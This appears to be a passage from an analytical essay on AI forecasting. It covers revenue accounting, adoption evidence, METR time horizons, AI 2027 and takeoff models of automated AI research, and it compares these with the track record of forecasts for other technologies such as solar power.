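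A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue over the past year. If monthly revenue doubles steadily over 12 months from $1 billion to $2 billion, the run rate at the end is $24 billion, but revenue for the year is only about $18 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $46 billion a year at that pace, and its run rate passed $65 billion in July. Forecasts of "2026 revenue" and "annualised revenue at the end of 2026" can therefore differ by tens of billions of dollars even when the forecasters agree about the business.

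Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic uses gross counting, so it records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net counting for certain partner sales and records only its own share. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

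This difference explains most of a confusing correction in autumn 2026. In September, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. In October, it turned out to be about $50 billion, though OpenAI hadn't lost any sales. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue on a gross basis, because investors had wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's.

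No standard percentage converts gross revenue to net. According to a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic pays partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and such sales made up half of its revenue last year. On those figures, net counting would lower Anthropic's revenue by only 8%, from $65 billion to about $60 billion. Gross counting raised OpenAI's revenue by 40%, so OpenAI must record a much smaller share of its partner sales than Anthropic would under net counting.

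Mixing the methods distorts a growth forecast even more. OpenAI started 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion. Growth to $50 billion in about nine months is a factor of 2.5, and another nine months at that pace would bring it to $125 billion. A forecaster who used the $70 billion without adjusting it would calculate a factor of 3.5 and forecast $245 billion. Todd counts a total of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July, earlier than most forecasters expected, but adding up the companies' own figures combines net with gross revenue.

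Even consistent revenue figures are only a rough measure of AI use. If the price of a given ability falls to a fifth in a year, customers can use five times as much of it while revenue stays flat. Revenue can also rise sharply because a few software companies run agents all day, while most offices work as they did before.

### The dispute over speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use them, and the slower process of adapting organisations to the technology. Faster progress in the laboratory doesn't speed up the later stages much, because these depend on habits, training, contracts and law. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous.

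In November 2026 they updated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. They now call AI transformative, expect rapid capability gains to continue, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects.

Their opponents think that sufficiently capable systems will remove many of these barriers themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies have to build a lot of software and procedures around weak models, but could bring in a strong one much as they would a remote employee. It would read internal documents, use the same programs as everyone else and ask colleagues questions. He added that such systems might arrive while companies were still integrating older ones,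 in which case the economic effect could be sudden.

Factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors, but an AI employee would need no new building. This is a good answer to the part of the argument about reorganisation, but a weaker one on liability and regulation. A hospital can't delegate legal responsibility to a model, even one that reads its documents well.

Slow adoption today can't settle the dispute between the two views, because Aschenbrenner also expected companies to struggle with the models that came before the AI remote worker he predicted. A more informative test is whether better models have led to faster adoption and larger savings in organisations that have changed little.

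### What usage data and experiments show so far

Generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than the personal computer did, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. The share of employed adults who used it for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. This is evidence against the view that people are slow even to try AI, which is one way to read Narayanan and Kapoor. But their main claim is about deeper change, and most workers still use AI for a small part of the week.

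The time saved per hour of AI-assisted work has not clearly increased. According to The FRED Blog, AI saved 1.6% of all work hours at the start of the series and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing by the share of hours assisted gives about 0.39 hours saved per assisted hour at first and 0.35 later. Replacing the 1.6% with the 1.4% that *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives for late 2024 lowers the earlier value to 0.34. Models improved greatly over this period, so the time saved per assisted hour should have risen if it depended only on capability. One possible explanation is that people began using AI for tasks where it is less useful, which would hide gains on the original tasks.

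Computing jobs are a good place to look for faster adoption, since AI is unusually strong at programming. The share of AI-assisted hours in those jobs grew by 65% between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, only a little more than the 54% for all workers. But nearly all of that growth came in the last two quarters. One or two readings from a small part of a survey aren't enough to support the faster view, though if the growth continues, it will be the best evidence for that view in these data.

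All of the time savings are workers' own estimates, and a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 gives a reason to distrust them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed that it had saved them 20%. They were experts working on large codebases they knew well, with the tools of early 2025, which is close to the hardest case for AI assistance, so the slowdown may not apply to other programmers. The misjudgement is more worrying, because surveys of time savings depend on workers estimating them correctly.

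Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, reporting the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. Both figures are probably underestimates, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI and some declined to take part. METR decided to redesign the study as a result. The improvement among the original developers suggests that better tools can produce gains without reorganisation, as the faster view predicts, but it doesn't show that their projects as a whole advanced faster.

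Effects on pay and working hours are harder to find. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, summarised in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, found average time savings of 3% from chatbots but no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. It ruled out effects larger than 1%. The study covers chatbots from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't measure the effects of agents.

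Todd notes that national statistics don't show large effects on GDP or employment either. But even if the surveys were right, the gains they imply would be hard to see in those statistics. The St. Louis Fed estimated in 2025 that savings of 1.4% of work hours meant a 1.1% rise in productivity. At the same ratio, the latest figure of 2.2% would mean a rise of about 1.7%, or about half a percentage point a year over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Ordinary variation in productivity growth could easily hide a rise of that size. The St. Louis Fed also points out that workers may take the time they save as extra breaks, in which case output doesn't rise at all.

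That 1.7% is already higher than one long-range forecast for 2035. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055, with the strongest boost to growth in the early 2030s. Either this forecast is too low or much of the time that workers report saving never becomes output. Policymakers who wait for visible effects on jobs or growth will be relying on the slowest of these signals.

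## Getting from a path to a date and from a date to a path

A path forecast gives a date once someone decides what level of capability counts as arrival. If a measure such as METR's time horizon stands at h today, doubles every d months and has to reach θ, then

months to arrival = d × log₂(θ ÷ h)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. A threshold eight times higher adds three doublings, which take one year if each takes four months and three years if each takes twelve. The same disagreement about the threshold therefore produces a range of dates three times as wide on the slower path.

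The table starts from the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 and gives the wait in years.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month (167 hours) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 2.9 | 5.6 | 9.5 |

Nobody knows which row describes an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Two forecasters worked on AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. One put the necessary horizon at six weeks and the other at ten years. Their thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, or about two years if the horizon doubles every four months. On a fast path, people can disagree widely about what a milestone requires and still give similar dates.

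Forecasters also change the threshold as they see new models. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his threshold from three years of work to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At his doubling time of four months, this change alone makes the arrival date about six months earlier on a steady trend.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project added a measure with a less arbitrary threshold. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and the method assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the engineers:

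- doublings needed: log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.2
- wait: 4.2 × 5 = 21 months, which gives May 2028

Raising the threshold to 32 delays the date by less than four months. The starting uplift matters more. If it is only 1.04 today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. If it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date is September 2027. Staff reports can't narrow this range much, because developers in METR's randomised trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up. A reader of the update also objected that a speed-up of any size multiplies human work and doesn't show that AI can do the work without humans.

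### When AI speeds up AI research

In a simple compute forecast, the forecaster chooses the growth rates and AI has no effect on them. Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes alongside its own newer version:

1. Effective compute determines what share of AI research and development (R&D) tasks AI can do.
2. That share, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines how much research gets done.
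3. Research raises software efficiency and with it effective compute, though each gain is harder to find than the last, and the loop starts again.

Davidson also included research on hardware and growing spending on chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper by Davidson and Houlden, leaves these out to look more closely at software progress after AI has taken over all the research.

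The 2023 model depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of research tasks and AI that can do all of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year without any help from AI, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two years to cross, and a gap of six would take six years. Help from AI would shorten both times. A wider gap gives a later date and a path that bends upward less sharply.

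AI Futures Project gives the model's original result as 2040 and Astral Codex Ten gives it as 2043, but they agree that newer data move it to around 2030.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 uses the same loop but sets the compute requirement by extending METR's time horizons. Its main equation is

dS/dt = RE × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency. RE is research effort, the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by its research taste (its skill in choosing experiments and learning from them). The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a hundredfold gain in software efficiency cuts its yearly growth rate to a tenth, unless research effort also rises tenfold.

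The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, becoming superintelligent along the way, until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

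With Eli Lifland's median settings, the new model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than Automated Coder. The closest version of the AI 2027 model gave January 2027. Weaker feedback before AI has automated coding accounts for about two of the five years between these dates. The old model implicitly assumed that software gains never get harder to find, and it contained a bug that exaggerated how much the AI systems of the next few years would speed up research. Slower growth in compute and staff adds a year, the need for compute to run experiments adds another, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs account for the remaining year. AI Futures Project says these modelling corrections changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

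### Criticism of the models

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that one of them can move its forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier because it thinks AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. Kokotajlo found that a steady exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. A steady exponential with a faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

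The original AI 2027 model was more extreme. In one version the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The sum of all those doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, and the threshold and the starting horizon don't affect when that happens. A critic who pointed this out in 2025 also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. The curves matched the past about equally well, but one gave a horizon of a few months in 2030 and the other gave an infinite horizon.

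Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and paid the critic a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He still thought acceleration plausible, especially at long horizons, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one day to ten. He also defended including important factors for which nobody has good data, because leaving one out amounts to assuming it has no effect. That is a reasonable way to organise guesses, but the resulting dates still rest on those guesses, even after thousands of simulations.

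METR's alternative, by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It makes deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates quite all the research. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people have to do the rest, research labour speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f)

which is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 10 when it does 90% and 100 when it does 99%. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and Kwa thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it.

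The agreement between the two models is weaker support than it looks. Kwa took some of his parameter values from other timeline models and spent about 15 hours on the whole project. He also says nobody can usefully test his model against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

AI Futures Project accepted much of the criticism of time horizons. Its August update says the method has "huge weaknesses" and adds two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on company revenue. All three gave similar dates for Automated Coder. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

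### Three views of takeoff

Knowing when Automated Coder will arrive isn't enough to tell how fast AI will improve afterwards. On the *rapid* view, AI goes from doing AI research to far surpassing people within months or about a year, because each improvement brings the next one sooner. On the *gradual* view, AI speeds up research, but ideas get harder to find at about the same rate, so takeoff lasts several years and still depends on more chips. On the *persistent-bottleneck* view, steps that AI can't speed up, such as experiments or training runs, hold back the whole process.

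*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki, reviews the evidence on the dispute between the first two views. The dispute depends on r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1, holds a steady pace if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. One study of past AI progress puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

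The AI Futures Model gives less support to the rapid view. If only research taste improves, with no extra chips or coding, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last at median settings, but the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Takeoff can still be fairly quick without faster doublings because the supply of compute keeps growing. After adjusting the model's output, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years.

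A bottleneck matters most if the inputs to research are complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose labour and compute contribute equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

research output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ labour + 0.5 ÷ compute)

If labour and compute both start at 1, output is 1. With unlimited labour and no extra compute, output rises only to 2. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no such ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline, labour and compute are strong substitutes, which favours rapid takeoff. But they conclude that compute may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs.

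Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at full scale. Chan and colleagues say that such experiments sometimes can, and that the question needs more data. The AI Futures modellers are just as uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to about 200 for the factor by which unlimited coding labour would speed up research.

The remaining human tasks may also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between better AI doing already automated tasks with less compute and taking over tasks that only people could do before. When tasks are complements, efficiency gains on automated tasks soon stop helping, because the human tasks limit overall progress. Rapid takeoff therefore requires AI to keep taking over new kinds of work.

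Training runs are another constraint, since they can take three months or more and a company can't benefit fully from a better algorithm until it has trained a model with it. AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026, which lowered the probability it gives to very fast takeoffs.

None of this evidence rules out any of the three views. The estimates of r come from a period when companies were adding both chips and researchers, whereas a software-only takeoff would multiply the researchers without adding chips. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it.

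### AI 2027 as a test case

AI 2027 describes AI's progress from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, with numbers for many of the steps. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. AI 2027 therefore forecasts both a date and an unusually detailed path.

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline in *AI 2027* roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. It was never the authors' shared median, and by publication Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year, which can be well before the median when a distribution has a long tail. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers later compared this most likely year with the authors'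 new medians and so exaggerated how far their views had moved.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. It estimates a pace of progress for each numerical prediction, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Aggregating individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse method.

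The results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

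In July 2026 a preliminary analysis raised the overall figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of this increase may come from changes in the grading, because the August version dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. The authors also graded their own work, although they published a spreadsheet of their estimates.

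Their time-horizon prediction has two grades because of a mistake in the original publication. The graph published with AI 2027 showed a hand-tuned curve, in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last, instead of an output of the timelines model. Lifland has said that he ran out of time to replace it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's speed. Both curves lead to a superhuman coder at about the same time, but the model's curve rises more slowly at first and faster later.

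### Rescaling the scenario

A measured pace gives a new date if one assumes that the rest of the path keeps its shape. AI Futures Project counts from April 2025, or 2025.25:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ pace

Takeoff in the scenario runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 1.75 to 2.75 years after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these intervals become 2.69 and 4.23 years.

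| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not adopt the first row as their forecast because they expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, so the average pace since 2025 would overstate later progress. When they used the AI Futures Model to account for this slowdown, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their personal forecasts in February differed from both because they combined the scenario's pace with other evidence. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, followed by a takeoff of about a year, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s, followed by a takeoff of about two years.

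In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included METR's newer test suite, the strong results of new models and the rapid spread of coding agents. Both moved their dates slightly earlier again in August. The 75% pace implied mid-2027, but Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

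He was right to give the rescaled date little weight. A single multiplier assumes that everything is behind by the same proportion, and the grades show that it isn't. It also matters which parts are behind. If revenue lags but AI's contribution to research is on schedule, the feedback loop can still start on time. If the contribution to research lags, takeoff could come much later than the average pace implies.

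### Working backward from a claimed date

A date forecast can also give a path. If someone says that AI will reach a threshold in a certain month, we should expect to see certain things beforehand, and we can check for them without waiting for the deadline. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research worked out intermediate predictions for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, since Anthropic had published hardly any.

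Redwood Research first made Anthropic's forecast testable. It inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI could do virtually all AI R&D without human help. It would count the forecast as false if AI clearly couldn't do this or similar work in other fields by July 2027. It interpreted "we expect" as a probability of about 50% and took March 2027 as the arrival date.

Redwood Research's second step was to choose the shape of the path, which it borrowed from AI 2027, where a comparable level of capability arrives in September 2027. In October 2025, real progress seemed about four months behind the scenario, at roughly its June 2025 level. So 27 months of the scenario had to fit into the 17 months that remained, around 60% of the original length. In AI 2027, a superhuman coder comes six months before powerful AI, so in the compressed version it comes about three and a half months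 before, in December 2026. Redwood Research set the earlier milestones by working back from there, with some judgement about how quickly progress accelerates.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | The starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes one-day engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
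| September 2026 | about 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | not given | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | not given | Does virtually all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | not given | Meets the description of powerful AI |

These milestones refer to engineering work inside an AI company, where tasks are messier than those in METR's tests. Redwood Research guessed that a model's horizon on such work is about half its METR horizon. By that estimate, the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 corresponds to about 13 or 14 hours. That is above the one-day milestone for March but far below the two weeks expected in June, so public models were about eight months late. Companies also have stronger unreleased models. Counting those would reduce the delay, but they would have to be far ahead of the public models to remove it.

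Evidence from inside the companies is more mixed. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April was ahead of the June milestone, but Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up in August was well behind it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 1% of its R&D work with only high-level supervision in March and 26% in August. A log-odds line through these two values reaches 99% in April 2027, close to the claimed date. But a small error in the 1% figure would change the slope a great deal, and the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

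AI progress also speeds up less than engineering does. Redwood Research estimates that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because compute and research decisions would still limit it. This is hard to reconcile with Cotra's conclusion that AI has already helped Anthropic progress at twice its earlier rate. Either AI contributes more to research than estimates of coding speed suggest, or some of the acceleration has another cause.

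A missed milestone should lower the probability of the date but not to zero, since a breakthrough could still make up the lost time. The size of the drop depends on how likely the miss was if the date is right and how likely it was if the date is wrong. Suppose AI had a 20% chance of falling short of the September milestone if powerful AI were coming in March 2027, and a 95% chance otherwise. After a miss, a forecaster who began at 50% should go down to about 17%, and one who began at 6%, as Redwood Research did, should go down to about 1%.

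Redwood Research also wrote down beforehand how it would respond to different outcomes. It had expected METR's horizon to reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, so 27 hours is longer than it expected but shorter than the compressed timeline required. It had said that in this case it would move its own dates earlier, and that Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

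## Evidence from forecasts of other technologies

AI has no widely accepted arrival date yet, and most measures of AI go back only a few years, so we have to look at other technologies to see how forecasting methods perform over ten or twenty years. Researchers have checked old predictions that something would exist by a certain year (date forecasts) and old predictions of how costs would change over time (path forecasts).

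### Dated predictions

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but a single list can't show which methods work best.

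*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasting methods. The paper's project first checked 310 forecasts and later 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Of nine attributes, including the type of technology and the kind of publication, only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. In the larger sample, six of the eight methods did better than random guessing.

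Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If this is true of AI, researchers are a good source on which abilities are feasible, but surveys mostly ask them for dates. In the same study, predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, which counts against the common belief that technologists always expect things too soon.

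Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, is sceptical of such evidence. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and even when a forecast is precise, it can be hard to find out what happened. He thinks the existing retrospective studies, including the one by Fye and colleagues, share many of these problems. In the larger sample, the team judged 2,092 of 2,279 forecasts specific enough to assess, but verified only about half of those. The team also failed to build a model to predict which forecasts would be accurate, so knowing a forecast's method and horizon isn't enough to judge how far to trust it.

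### How errors grow with the horizon

Forecasts of costs are easier to score than forecasts of inventions, because the error in a price forecast can be measured. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six cost-forecasting formulas on past data, a method called hindcasting. The data covered 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years for each.

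Wright's law, in which each doubling of cumulative production lowers the unit cost by a constant percentage, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction. If production doubles every two years and costs fall 20% in that time, both laws fit the data equally well, and their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes.

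A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Adding inputs can therefore make a forecast worse, which is a reason for caution about AI forecasting models with dozens of parameters.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

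y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's random shock, with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the trend τ years from the latest value. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which add up over the years. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope and exceeds the first when the horizon is longer than the record. The typical error is the square root of the variance.

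| Horizon | Typical error with 6 past steps | Typical error with 33 past steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.1K | 1.0K |
| 5 years | 3.0K | 2.4K |
| 10 years | 5.2K | 3.6K |
| 20 years | 9.3K | 5.7K |

For solar panels, the drift is about −0.10 a year and K is 0.15. With six past steps, the formula's central forecast is that the price in five years will be 61% of today's. One typical error either side gives a range from 39% to 96%.

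Dividing a forecast's error by the yearly drift converts the error into years of progress. For solar panels, the five-year error of 0.45 equals about four and a half years. Transistor costs had a larger K, 0.24, but their drift was −0.50, so their five-year error equals only about a year and a half. When a trend is fast relative to its noise, a forecast can be wrong about the level by a factor of two and still be fairly close on the date.

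Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but typical errors were about 1.4 times as large as the formula implied. The predicted errors matched the data well when they assumed that 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next year's change. There was some evidence that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

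The forecasts were more accurate when they extended the trend from the latest value than when they returned to a line fitted through all the data, especially when forecasting only a short way ahead. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes in the main test. For AI time horizons since March 2025, short windows of data have instead given the closest forecasts, but that is a single series over less than two years.

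The method worked on average across the hindcasts, even though some of the trends changed speed. But a forecast for a single technology can still be wrong if its trend has just changed speed. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that space launch costs follow Wright's law closely, but have fallen faster with experience since about 2010.

The sample also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. They chose which to remove using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

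### Experts and trend lines compared

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. They did the same with forecasts from the same period that they produced using versions of Wright's and Moore's laws. The longest horizon was ten years.

The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion reflected.

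CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* acknowledges that six related technologies in one period are a small sample. A single shift towards clean energy could have made most of the forecasts wrong. Experts are also sometimes too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The experts' narrow ranges are a clearer fault than their pessimism, because they left too little room for error in either direction.

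Experts may forecast costs better by rating a technology's characteristics than by estimating the costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. The forecaster then looks up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. Forecasters can use this method before a technology has a long record of its own, but they need comparable older technologies.

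### Solar power and the price of a slow path

The largest failure of path forecasting in these studies concerns solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which combine energy, economics and climate and inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

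On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and all of them were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would leave costs at 77% of their starting level, and even a 6% yearly fall would leave them at 54%. They actually fell to about 20%, which would have taken 62 years at 2.6% a year.

Many of these models included Wright's law, but the modellers also limited how quickly solar could spread and set floors below which costs could not fall. These constraints all made the projections more pessimistic, though each may have looked prudent, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. A 2010 forecast that used Wright's law without such constraints came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than the models did. Cotra made a similarly cautious adjustment in her biological anchors model when she lowered the measured rate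 of algorithmic progress.

The modelling teams call their results projections, not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about policy. But governments use them to judge what climate policy will cost, so the error matters whatever the name. Way and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole energy system under three scenarios, using forecasts based on Wright's law for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (which make hydrogen):

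- In the fast transition, the world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050.
- In the slow transition, it does so by around 2070.
- In the third scenario, fossil fuels continue to dominate.

The fast transition had about an 80% chance of costing less than continuing with fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. The expected saving up to 2070 was about $12 trillion with future costs discounted at 1.4% a year, and $5 trillion at 5%. The slow transition saved less because the world would keep buying fossil fuels for longer. By contrast, the IPCC estimated in 2022 that a decarbonisation path likely to keep warming below 2°C would reduce GDP in 2050 by 1.3% to 2.7%. More realistic cost forecasts can therefore show that a policy that looks expensive will probably save money.

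These savings are forecasts that assume countries build the equipment on schedule. The 80% is not the chance that a fast transition will happen. Way and colleagues say the belief that clean energy would be expensive caused much of the weak response to climate change over 40 years, but their model can't show how governments would have acted with better forecasts.

A pessimistic forecast can also be partly self-fulfilling. If costs fall because manufacturers gain experience, a government that waits for cheaper solar panels slows the fall in cost. If costs fall with time regardless of production, waiting does less harm. Past data can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because production has increased over time. Way and colleagues repeated their analysis using Moore's law, in which costs fall with time alone, and reached similar conclusions.

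*Clean technology cost projections* reports that many later projections are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries, and warns that this can misdirect infrastructure planning.

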